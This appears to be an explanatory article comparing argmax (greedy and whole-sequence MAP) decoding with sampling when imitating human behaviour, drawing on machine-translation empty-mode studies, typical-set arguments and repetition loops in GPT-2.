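# Argmax imitation versus sampled imitation of human behaviour

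## Two ways to turn a model of a person into actions

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns how to act from records of how a person or large group, the demonstrator, acted. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which engineers use supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation in which it occurred. The first stage of training a large language model works this way, with the people who wrote the training text as demonstrators and tokens (words or pieces of words) as the actions.

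Such training produces probabilities, and the imitator still needs a rule for turning them into actions. Suppose the model puts 60% on one action and 40% on another. The imitator can always take the most likely action, a rule called argmax (the argument at which a function reaches its maximum). Or it can draw an action at random, so that it takes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The same model can produce very different behaviour under the two rules. Lifelike behaviour is not necessarily safe, because the person being copied might sometimes do dangerous things, and behaviour that is odd for a person might be harmless.

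### The rules written out

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat demonstrator and imitator alike as policies, which pick actions given the past interactions with the environment. Write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. A whole run of actions, such as a sentence, a game or a day's work, is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

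$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ contains everything that happened before step $t$. (Strictly, the formula holds when the demonstrator supplies every step, as a writer does. In a game or an office other people's moves multiply in as well, and the imitator cannot choose those.)

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable outcome. Next actions have a distribution and so do whole trajectories, and each distribution has its own mode, which gives "do the likeliest thing" two readings. Stepwise argmax imitation takes the likeliest action at every step:

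$$\hat a_t=\arg\max_{a}\ \pi(a\mid h_t)$$

Whole-sequence argmax imitation finds the most probable complete trajectory and carries it out:

$$(a^*_1,\dots,a^*_T)=\arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Sampled imitation draws each action with the probability that the model gives it:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Language researchers call stepwise argmax greedy decoding and whole-sequence argmax maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) classify greedy decoding as an approximation to MAP decoding that takes little compute but may not find the most likely sequence. Checking every sequence is infeasible because there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token sentences over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Beam search is the usual compromise, and keeps a few of the best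 partial sequences at each step. More sophisticated search methods sometimes find the most likely sequence, which in machine translation is often an empty sentence.

With sampling, drawing actions one at a time is mathematically equivalent to drawing a complete trajectory from $P$, because the step probabilities multiply to give the trajectory's probability. A sampler therefore produces whole sentences, or whole working days, with the probabilities $P$ assigns them, without looking ahead.

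### How the two argmax rules come apart

Suppose a person starts with action A 40% of the time and action B 60% of the time. After A she always continues the same way, and after B she splits evenly between two continuations. The three possible trajectories therefore have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Stepwise argmax picks the most likely action at each step, so it starts with B and ends up on a trajectory with probability 0.3. Whole-sequence argmax picks the most likely trajectory, which has probability 0.4 and starts with A instead.

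Huang and Yuan (2023) object to the stepwise rule in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*. They argue that choosing token by token amounts to preferring the sequence AC to the sequence BC just because A is more likely than B, an inference that probability theory does not justify.

Engineers rarely face a bare choice between argmax and sampling, because most systems have a dial between them, the temperature $\tau$:

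$$\pi_\tau(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi(a\mid h)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid h)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1, so sampling approaches stepwise argmax. For example, a 60/40 choice becomes about 69/31 at $\tau=0.5$ and 98/2 at $\tau=0.1$. Raising $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

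It is tempting to think that turning the temperature down also moves the system gradually towards the most probable whole sequence. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe a version of this as a common misconception. Raising each step's probabilities to a power is a different operation from raising the probabilities of complete trajectories to that power, and the A/B case shows how different. The table gives the share of runs that start with A:

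| Temperature $\tau$ | Lower the temperature at each step | Raise whole trajectories to the power $1/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 31% | 47% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 61% |
| 1/8 | 4% | 83% |

The columns move in opposite directions. At a temperature of 1/2, the stepwise rule adds the probabilities of the two B trajectories and then squares the sum, so B's weight is $(0.3+0.3)^2=0.36$. The whole-trajectory rule squares each probability before adding, so B's weight is $0.09+0.09=0.18$. A's weight is 0.16 under both rules. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) attributes the difference to temperature comparing next tokens without information about the answers they lead to.

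Karan and Du were trying to improve answers to maths and coding problems, not to imitate a person. They report that approximate whole-sequence sharpening nearly matched, and sometimes beat, further training with reinforcement learning. Exact sharpening needs a sum over every possible sequence. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that the approximate methods, including Karan and Du's, do not sample from the intended distribution when given realistic amounts of computation. So in practice "low temperature" nearly always refers to what the left-hand column describes.

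### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

For long sequences, whole-sequence argmax would be a very poor model of the demonstrator, even if someone could compute it and even though it picks the single sequence the demonstrator is most likely to produce. A simple example with a coin shows why.

If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. The probability of that sequence is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But only one sequence is all heads, while roughly $1.4\times10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they come up about 8% of the time.

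Information theory has a name for the sequences that actually turn up. Measure the surprise of a sequence as $-\log_2$ of its probability, in bits. The entropy $H$ is the average surprise per flip, and for this coin it is about 0.97 bits. The typical set contains the sequences whose surprise per flip lies close to that average:

$$\left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_n)-H\right|<\varepsilon$$

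With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$, exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads meet the condition, and together they hold about 97% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is not typical because its surprise, 0.74 bits per flip, is well below the range the condition allows.

The effect grows with the length of the sequence. All heads comes up more than a fifth of the time with three flips, but only 0.6% of the time with ten. The chance of landing outside the typical set also shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for collections of texts drawn from a language model in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. If each text's surprise has variance $V$, the chance that the average over $N$ texts differs from the entropy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$. For the coin, the same inequality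 gives a loose upper bound of 23% for 100 flips (the true figure is about 3%) and 0.2% for 10,000.

Argmax picks the most likely option, however small its lead. Welleck and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the most likely run of 100 flips is all heads. An argmax imitator of that coin would always produce heads, just like an argmax imitator of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time.

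A worker who has a 2% chance of taking a break in any given minute takes between nine and ten breaks, on average, in a 480-minute day. Her chance of getting through the day without one is $0.98^{480}$, or about 1 in 16,000. The argmax imitator never takes a break, because in every minute she is 98% likely to carry on working. It therefore produces a day that she would almost certainly never have. Choosing the most probable whole day, instead of the most probable action each minute, gives the same result because the minutes are independent. Lowering the sampling temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. At 0.7 the imitator takes fewer than two breaks a day on average, and at 0.5 it takes about one a week.

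A real worker gets more tired the longer she works, so the 2% chance of a break in each minute should rise with time since her last break. Even then, the stepwise imitator works straight through unless that chance passes 50%, in which case it stops at the same point every time.

Argmax's output also depends on the time step, which is an arbitrary choice. With one-minute steps, the imitator never takes a break. If we model the same worker by the hour, the chance of at least one break per hour is about 70%, so argmax puts a break in all eight hours of every day, though she does this on only about 6% of days. Sampling gives the right frequencies with either time step.

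The coin example also bears on advice from AI safety. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, an Alignment Forum post, reproduces a passage of fiction that sets out principles for building a limited AI system that its operators can correct. One principle is that a system searching for a solution should choose one that is unsurprising relative to its own probabilities, but not the least surprising one, because a solution at that extreme may be weird in other ways. The passage offers this as a design intuition, without proof. For long sequences, the typical set makes the intuition precise, because the demonstrator almost never produces the least surprising sequence.

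### Predicting a person and behaving like one

Argmax is popular partly because it is better than sampling at guessing what a person will do next, even though it produces unlifelike days.

Suppose a person chooses tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, and we score an imitator by how often its choice matches hers on the same occasion. Argmax always chooses tea, so it matches 60% of the time. A sampler matches when both choose tea or both choose coffee, which happens 52% of the time ($0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4$). No rule can do better than argmax here, because an imitator that chooses tea with probability $q$ matches with probability $0.4+0.2q$, which is largest at $q=1$. Argmax also scores higher on the worker's breaks, matching her in 98% of minutes, compared with about 96% for sampling.

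But only the sampler reproduces the 60/40 split. Over 20 mornings, the argmax imitator takes tea every time, which the person herself would do in only about one of every 27,000 such stretches. An evaluation that reports only next-action accuracy, such as the percentage of human choices a model predicts correctly, will rank the imitator that never drinks coffee, or never takes a break, above the one that behaves like the demonstrator.

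Argmax and sampling are correct in different senses. Argmax minimises prediction errors, and the two kinds of argmax minimise different ones. In the A/B case, guessing B gets the first action right 60% of the time, while guessing the A trajectory gets the whole sequence right 40% of the time, against 30% for either alternative. Both counts treat a near miss and a disaster alike, which is one reason the fewest errors need not mean the best conduct. Sampling from a perfect model produces actions with the same distribution as the person's own, so any statistic of her behaviour comes out right on average, including how often she does rare or regrettable things. Huang and Yuan state that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, the most probable output is provably optimal in many common settings. A sampled output may not be optimal, they add, but it is as good as the source it came from.

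Sampling depends heavily on the model's probabilities being the true ones. Suppose the model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1% per minute to a blunder that the worker never commits. A sampler will commit it on about 38% of days. At 1% per minute, it will do so on more than 99% of days. Argmax filters out such errors because they are never the likeliest action. Welleck and colleagues describe a similar problem in text generation, where sampling from the unmodified model can become incoherent because it picks unlikely tokens too often where the model is wrong. Argmax also works with a less accurate model, which only has to rank the best action first and can be quite wrong about the margin. But argmax can't distinguish a 2% probability caused by a flaw in the model from one that reflects the worker's real need for rest, so it removes both.

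Even an accurate model can mislead if it blends several people. If sixty people in an office always drink tea and forty always drink coffee, a model of the whole office gives the same 60/40 split as a model of one person who drinks tea 60% of the time and coffee otherwise. An imitator that samples from the office model each morning will match the overall split, but it will switch between drinks, which none of the hundred people do. A model that conditions on past choices avoids this, because after one coffee it should put nearly all its probability on coffee the next day.

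### The likeliest action and the likeliest policy

The phrase "maximum a posteriori" turns up in proposals for imitating people with a meaning quite different from MAP decoding, and the two are easy to mix up. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, asks whether many fast copies of human policies could keep dangerous AI from being built. Its author imagines putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other material, and recording what they type. Keystrokes are the actions and everything between them is observation. The imitator then takes the maximum a posteriori estimate over a set of candidate policies, and the operators freeze it once they are satisfied:

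$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ P(\pi)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The maximum here is over policies. $P(\pi)$ is the plausibility of each policy before any data, and the product is the probability, under that policy, of what the people actually typed. The most likely policy can be highly random, and the imitator can still sample its actions from $\hat\pi$ after choosing it.

Suppose three candidate policies for the worker are equally plausible at the start, with break probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2% per minute, and she takes ten breaks on the first day. The first break rules out the 0% policy. By the end of the day, the 2% policy is nearly nine times as probable as the 1% policy, so it is the MAP estimate. An imitator that samples from it averages nine or ten breaks a day, whereas one that always takes its most likely action takes none, exactly as the rejected 0% policy would.

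Picking one policy discards the 1% candidate, which still had about a tenth of the probability. The post's reason for accepting this is speed, since a frozen policy no longer has to track many hypotheses. The suggestion also assumes unlimited computation, a set of candidates that includes the true policy, and enough recorded behaviour before the freeze. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that starts out ignorant and can query the demonstrator as it goes. They prove an upper bound on the likelihood, when this imitator acts, of events that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

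## Machine translation and the most probable sentence

Engineers train a machine translation system on millions of sentences translated by people. The system learns the probability of each next word, given the source sentence and the translation so far, so it is an imitator whose demonstrators are human translators. It is also one of the few imitators for which researchers have computed the most probable complete trajectory, and for many source sentences that trajectory is an empty translation.

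### How to find the mode

There are too many possible translations to check them all, but a search can often find the most probable one without looking at most of the others. This works because each added word lowers a translation's probability by multiplying it by a number below 1.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search on the fact that adding words to a translation never raises its probability. They first run beam search and note the probability of the translation it finds. Then they search depth first, extending one opening word by word before backing up to try another, and abandon any opening that is already less probable than the most probable complete translation so far. If that translation has probability 1 in 10,000 and a three-word opening has probability 1 in 20,000, no continuation of the opening can be more probable than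 the translation, so the search skips them all. At every point it tries ending the sentence first, which often finds a more probable complete translation early and so rules out more openings. When no openings remain, the most probable translation found is certain to be the mode, the most probable translation under the model.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences, using a German translation model built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The table compares this search with the usual methods. BLEU measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

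| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (stepwise argmax) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search (whole-sequence argmax) | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Three other models had the same problem, at rates from 25.8% (for a larger Transformer) to 47.7%.

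Greedy decoding, which takes the argmax at each step, never produced an empty translation. Ending the sentence immediately is an unlikely first step, so greedy decoding picks a word instead, even though that word's probability is then split among the vast number of sentences that could follow from it. Beam search works because it usually fails to find the mode. Keeping more candidates brings it closer to the mode and makes the translations worse. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

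### What the samples look like

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) objected to judging a model by its mode, the most probable translation. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, drew 1,000 samples for every source sentence, and compared the samples with human translations.

The probability was spread very thinly across possible translations. On unseen sentences from the same sources as the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together accounted for between 16% and 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they accounted for 7% to 9% for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For over 40% of the German and English test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

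The mode itself has little probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) lists the exact modes of a Chinese-English system for ten randomly chosen short sentences, and their probabilities range from 0.05% to 8%. Empty translations were also rare in Eikema and Aziz's samples. Among unseen sentences from the training sources, between 7% and 29% produced at least one empty translation in 1,000 draws, and usually only one.

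The samples were reasonably close in length to the human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. Eikema and Aziz also counted single words, adjacent pairs of words, and pairs in the same order with gaps allowed. On most of these counts, the human translations were closest to the training data, followed by the samples and then beam search. So the samples, taken together, resemble the translators' work much more than the beam search output does.

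A single sampled translation is often worse, though. On METEOR, another score of similarity to a human translation, English-to-German samples averaged 20.5 on the test set, and beam search scored 34.9. In one other case there was no gap.

Some of the gap is an artefact of the scoring, since a second human translator would also differ from the reference. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), has a toy example with four-word sentences. Each slot has one common word with probability 10% and 90 rare words with probability 1% each. About 66% of sentences contain only rare words, and the sentence made of the four common words has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Yet that sentence gets the best average BLEU score against a randomly drawn reference, for the same reason that always guessing tea beats sampling. The rest of the gap presumably arises because the model gives too much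 probability to bad words and the sampler sometimes picks them, but METEOR can't separate the two effects.

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and picks the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation resembles almost nothing else in the set, so the method does not pick it. With 30 samples, the method averaged 28.8 METEOR across the six test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for single samples, though it scored lower than beam search on German. As imitation, it shares some of argmax's weakness, because with enough samples it would pick the same central translation every time, which a group of translators would not do.

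### Three explanations for the empty mode

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, calling the result a "massive failure" to account for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning. Other researchers they cite suspect the training objective, which may underestimate how much better a correct translation is than a shorter one.

Eikema and Aziz argued that the mode would be a poor summary even of a good model, because the probability is spread over so many translations. This is the earlier point about the typical set, and it explains why the mode is unrepresentative but not why it is empty. The most probable sequence of a hundred flips of a 60/40 coin is all heads, which is atypical but no shorter than any other sequence.

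Yoshida and colleagues offered a third explanation, in which the model may be perfect and the fault lies in a tiny amount of noise in the training data. Suppose that 1 training pair in 1,000 has an empty translation because of some clerical slip, and that the model learns the data exactly. Take a sentence that needs 20 words in translation, where the likeliest word at each position has probability 0.6. The best real translation then has probability

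$$0.6^{20}\approx3.7\times10^{-5}$$

while the empty translation has probability $10^{-3}$, which is 27 times higher. The mode is empty even though 99.9% of the training translations are fine. A sampler would produce an empty translation only once in 1,000 attempts.

The example also reproduces the effect of length. A 13-word translation is still more probable than the empty one (0.0013 against 0.001), but a 14-word translation is less probable (0.0008). For the 20-word sentence to be more probable than the empty one, the noise would have to fall below about 1 pair in 27,000.

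Yoshida and colleagues give a general version. If there are $N$ equally likely good outputs, and noise replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the data with one of $M$ equally likely bad outputs, a bad output becomes the mode when

$$\varepsilon>\frac{1}{1+N/M}$$

With 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, more than a third of the data has to be noise before a bad translation becomes the most probable. For an abstract of a scientific paper, they suppose $2^{100}$ good versions, and then a noise rate of $7.9\times10^{-30}$ is enough. They call the bad outputs low-entropy distractors, meaning that there are few of them, so each gets a large share of the noise.

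The opposite kind of noise harms sampling more than argmax. If each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10% chance of a random spelling mistake, a sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, while the most probable story contains none. Only about 1 sample in 38,000 would have no mistakes. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) So whole-sequence argmax removes scattered mistakes but favours rare outcomes that always look the same.

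The rare outcome can also be genuine behaviour rather than noise. The office worker in the earlier example gets through a day without a break about once in 16,000 days, and that was still her most probable day. If she also phones in sick one day in 200, the sick day becomes the most probable, because it is a single simple trajectory. A whole-sequence argmax imitator would then phone in sick every day.

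### Testing the explanations

Real training data contain empty translations. Yoshida's thesis reports that in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English pairs have German text and no English. At that rate, the empty translation is more probable than any real one if a sentence has more than about 256 equally good translations. But half of the affected German texts are at most 35 characters long, so the rate is presumably lower for long sentences, where most of the empty modes occur.

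The thesis recounts how Ott and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of noise by adding training pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source. With 1% of such pairs, beam search with 20 candidates lost 3.3 BLEU points. With 10%, accuracy more than halved for every method except greedy search. This is good evidence that a small amount of uniform noise disproportionately harms methods that search for the mode, but it can't show that noise caused the empty modes in ordinary systems.

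The number of acceptable answers matters as well. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same architecture to translate and to correct grammar, where a sentence usually has only a few good corrections. In grammar correction, the mode had an average probability of 40% and was not too short. Beam search always found it when keeping more than ten candidates. In translation, beam search still missed the mode for over 20% of sentences when keeping 500. So a flaw in the architecture can't produce bad modes by itself.

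That result fits both the noise argument and Eikema and Aziz's argument. But Stahlberg and colleagues had filtered their translation data by language and length, which should have removed most empty translations, and wide beam searches still gave worse and shorter output. This counts against the simplest version of the noise argument.

Yoshida's thesis replies that filtered data can still contain truncated translations, such as a German sentence about a song's lyrics paired with the single word "And". Since these stop at various points, a model trained on them could reasonably give some probability to stopping before the first word. Yoshida asks who would bet $1,000 to win $1 that a test set contains no empty translations. The thesis also cites Shi and colleagues (2020), who gave the model a different end-of-sentence marker for each position, so that what it learned about stopping at one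 position could not carry over to another. Beam search then produced empty translations much less often. If this explanation is right, the model's error is an understandable generalization from truncated translations.

In Yoshida and colleagues' Chinese-English system, the empty translation was the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences, and this happened more often with longer sentences. The probability of the empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but the probability of the best non-empty translation fell faster.

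The same paper gives the clearest evidence that noise is not the only cause. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on short stories and searched for its most probable final sentence. That sentence was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories, although the training stories were clean. The researchers call this model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

So the mode is empty when the empty output has a small probability and there are so many good outputs that none of them has a higher one. Either noise or model error can produce that small probability, which averaged 4 or 5 parts in 10,000 in the story model. An error of that size would be hard to remove by training, because removing it would raise the probability of each real ending by only about 0.05%. Stahlberg and Byrne were probably right that their model was wrong, but "massive" describes the error's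 effect on the mode much better than its size.

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, considers all existing explanations incomplete and emphasises how hard it is to generalise to contexts the model has never seen. He says good modes are ["not to be expected either"](Eikema), without claiming they are impossible.

### Fixing the length

If a few bad outputs are hiding good ones, it should help to exclude them. The natural way to exclude empty translations is to search only among those of a given length $L$:

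$$y^*_L=\arg\max_{y:\,|y|=L}P(y\mid x)$$

Stahlberg and Byrne first required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence. Many outputs were then only 30% to 50% as long as the source, and they concluded that the model was generally biased towards short translations. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. The comparison covers only 48.3% of the test sentences, because the search was slow, and it relies on a length that would not be known in practice. Even so, the result is some evidence against Eikema and Aziz's claim that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

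Yoshida and colleagues computed exact modes, the most probable translations, at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. It is sensible despite being less probable than the empty one, so low probability can't be what makes a mode bad.

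They describe these modes as almost always fluent and relevant if the length is sufficient. The examples they print are a little worse than that. At eight tokens, a sentence about eight victims whose bodies were never found becomes "The remains of eight victims remained." At ten tokens, a sentence meaning "Leave your parents to me" becomes "Leave it to me to trust my parents." Twelve tokens is also short for a real sentence, and exact search at more realistic lengths required too much computation.

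### Exact modes of larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues ran the unrestricted search on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers trained further to follow instructions. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer, which fits the pattern from grammar correction.

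These models had bad modes besides the empty one. LLaMA often repeated the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output". Fixing the length would not remove these, so the researchers trained a classifier to steer LLaMA's beam search towards better answers. Human raters preferred the steered answers 55% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5%.

These models are now old, and nobody appears to have published exact modes for newer ones. The closest later work is *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which uses depth-first search with a probability cut-off to collect candidate answers to ARC puzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems. Its aim is to solve the puzzles, and a puzzle with one correct answer is a much easier case for the mode than an open-ended request.

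The most probable answers of current chatbots are hard to guess. Yoshida argues in his thesis that if there are $2^{100}$ good sonnets on a subject, a short refusal such as "I can't" could easily be more probable than any one of them. But when he asked GPT-4 for the same sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the answers began with "Upon". With so little variety, the most probable answer might well be a sonnet.

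## Open-ended writing by the likeliest next word

In translation, greedy decoding (taking the likeliest next word at every step) scored almost as well as beam search and never produced an empty translation. It does much worse at continuing a story or an article, where there is no source sentence to follow and thousands of next sentences would be acceptable. Typically the model writes a few reasonable sentences and then repeats one of them until it reaches the length limit.

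### Repetition in GPT-2

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured this on GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page, at most 40 tokens long, and compared them with what people had written. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

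The table also gives the perplexity of each kind of text, a measure of how hard that text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a 12-sided die.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, keeping 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
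| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 (explained below) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Almost three-quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. Beam search looped less often, but its loop rate fell with wider beams largely because the passages got shorter. With 64 candidates or more, GPT-2 tended to produce the empty mode again, stopping straight after the prompt.

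The words people wrote had an average probability of about 8% under the model (1/12.38, a geometric mean), compared with about 67% for the words chosen by greedy decoding. A more thorough search for probable text would only move further from human writing, because human text is already far less probable than what beam search found.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of human language, because people avoid saying what their listeners could have guessed, and a text made only of predictable words would defeat that purpose. They infer that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective are unlikely to solve the problem. The conjecture may be right, but the gap in probability is weak evidence for it, because the same gap appears in random sequences that communicate nothing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a typical sequence of flips is less probable than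 an equally long run of heads.

The coin example doesn't explain the repetition loops, though. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so a model that had learned this exactly would rarely rank a repetition first.

### How a loop forms

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that 0.02% of sentences in a large collection of Wikipedia articles are immediately repeated. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on these articles. Under greedy decoding, it wrote over and over that a lunar crater was "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands".

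To see why, they fed the model a sentence followed by up to 100 copies of it, and recorded the probability of each word in each copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". In all three collections, over 90% of the words were more probable the second time. With more copies, the average probability rose until it levelled off. This happened even with the random words, though the probability rose faster for ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with.

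A loop in greedy decoding starts with a sentence made of very likely words. When the next sentence begins, the context is much the same, so the same opening word may well be the most likely again. The word that followed it last time was already likely, and is now likelier still because it appears in the context. Each matching word makes the next match more probable, until the model has repeated the whole sentence. The model then has two examples to copy instead of one, which makes a third more probable than the second was.

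Greedy decoding can't leave a repetition loop, because it would have to choose a word that isn't the most likely one. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes such loops running until the system reaches its length limit. A sampler can usually leave the loop. If each word in a 15-word repetition has a probability of 90%, a sampler completes the repetition about one time in five. At 99% per word, it completes the repetition 86% of the time and produces about six more copies on average before it leaves the loop.

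Induction heads are a known mechanism for this copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes them as parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. This is mostly useful, since names and set phrases recur throughout a document.

Some of the self-reinforcement may be accurate prediction. Suppose that in ordinary documents 1 sentence in 5,000 repeats the one before it, and that 1 document in 100,000 is junk that repeats a single sentence throughout. The chance that the second sentence of a document repeats the first is about 0.02%. After one repetition, the chance of another is about 5%, because the document might be junk, and after two it is over 99%. On these numbers, greedy decoding from a perfect model would also keep repeating the sentence if it ever reached two repetitions, so the error seems to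 lie in starting the loop.

Researchers disagree about whether the training data or the network causes repetitive output, a dispute that *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) summarises. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were, and found that repetitive training text was associated with repetitive output. Other researchers attribute the repetition to induction heads, the network's copying mechanism. The two accounts overlap, because how often word pairs repeat in the training text affects whether induction heads form. The dispute remains open because causal experiments require researchers to train their own models, so each experiment covers only a few models and one training recipe.

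Further training can reduce repetition, whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues used artificially repeated sentences to train their model to assign a lower probability to each further copy. They report that this reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Which texts readers prefer

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed a more general explanation of why very probable text reads badly. They hypothesise that a text $y$ seems human when its information content (another name for its surprise) is close to the average for human text, which they estimate by the entropy $H(q)$ of the model $q$:

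$$H(q)-\varepsilon\;\le\;-\log q(y)\;\le\;H(q)+\varepsilon$$

On this view, text with too little information is dull, and text with too much is hard to follow. The condition resembles the typical set from the coin example, although Meister and colleagues note that the theorem behind the typical set doesn't strictly cover language models.

They tested the hypothesis on stories by a version of GPT-2 and on news summaries by another model, BART. Each model wrote with greedy decoding, beam search and several other methods, including sampling. Five raters scored each text from 0 to 7 on qualities such as fluency and naturalness. The raters scored 200 texts for each method and task, over 3,000 in all, and saw the human version alongside them. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the average information content from 100 samples and set $\varepsilon$ to one standard deviation.

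Texts inside this range got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001). The best-rated texts, including the human ones, fell inside the range more often than random samples from the model, so the result isn't just due to most texts lying there anyway. The worst-rated texts tended to have much less information. For the stories, the human version came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%.

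This is good evidence against very predictable text. But fewer than 5% of the texts had more information than the range allows, so the study barely tested the other half of the hypothesis. It also can't separate predictability from repetition, because many of the low-information texts presumably came from greedy and beam search, and readers may have disliked the repetition.

### Cutting off the rare words

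Sampling avoids most loops, but text sampled from the model's full distribution is often incoherent. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, the sampled text in an article about stranded whales mentions the "umidauda", apparently an invented species of bird.

The perplexities in the table show the same problem. Sampled text had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text. If the model's probabilities were right, the two figures would be about equal. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely. The model may overestimate each one only slightly, but the errors add up. Suppose that tokens no writer would use have 2% of the probability at every step. A 200-token passage will then contain four of them on average, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. Each one also becomes part of the context for everything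 that follows.

Their remedy is nucleus sampling, also called top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and samples from it. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16% and 4%, then with $p=0.95$ it drops the last one and rescales the others to 52%, 31% and 17%. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which is too many where only one word makes sense and too few where hundreds do. Nucleus sampling came close to human text on both measures in the table.

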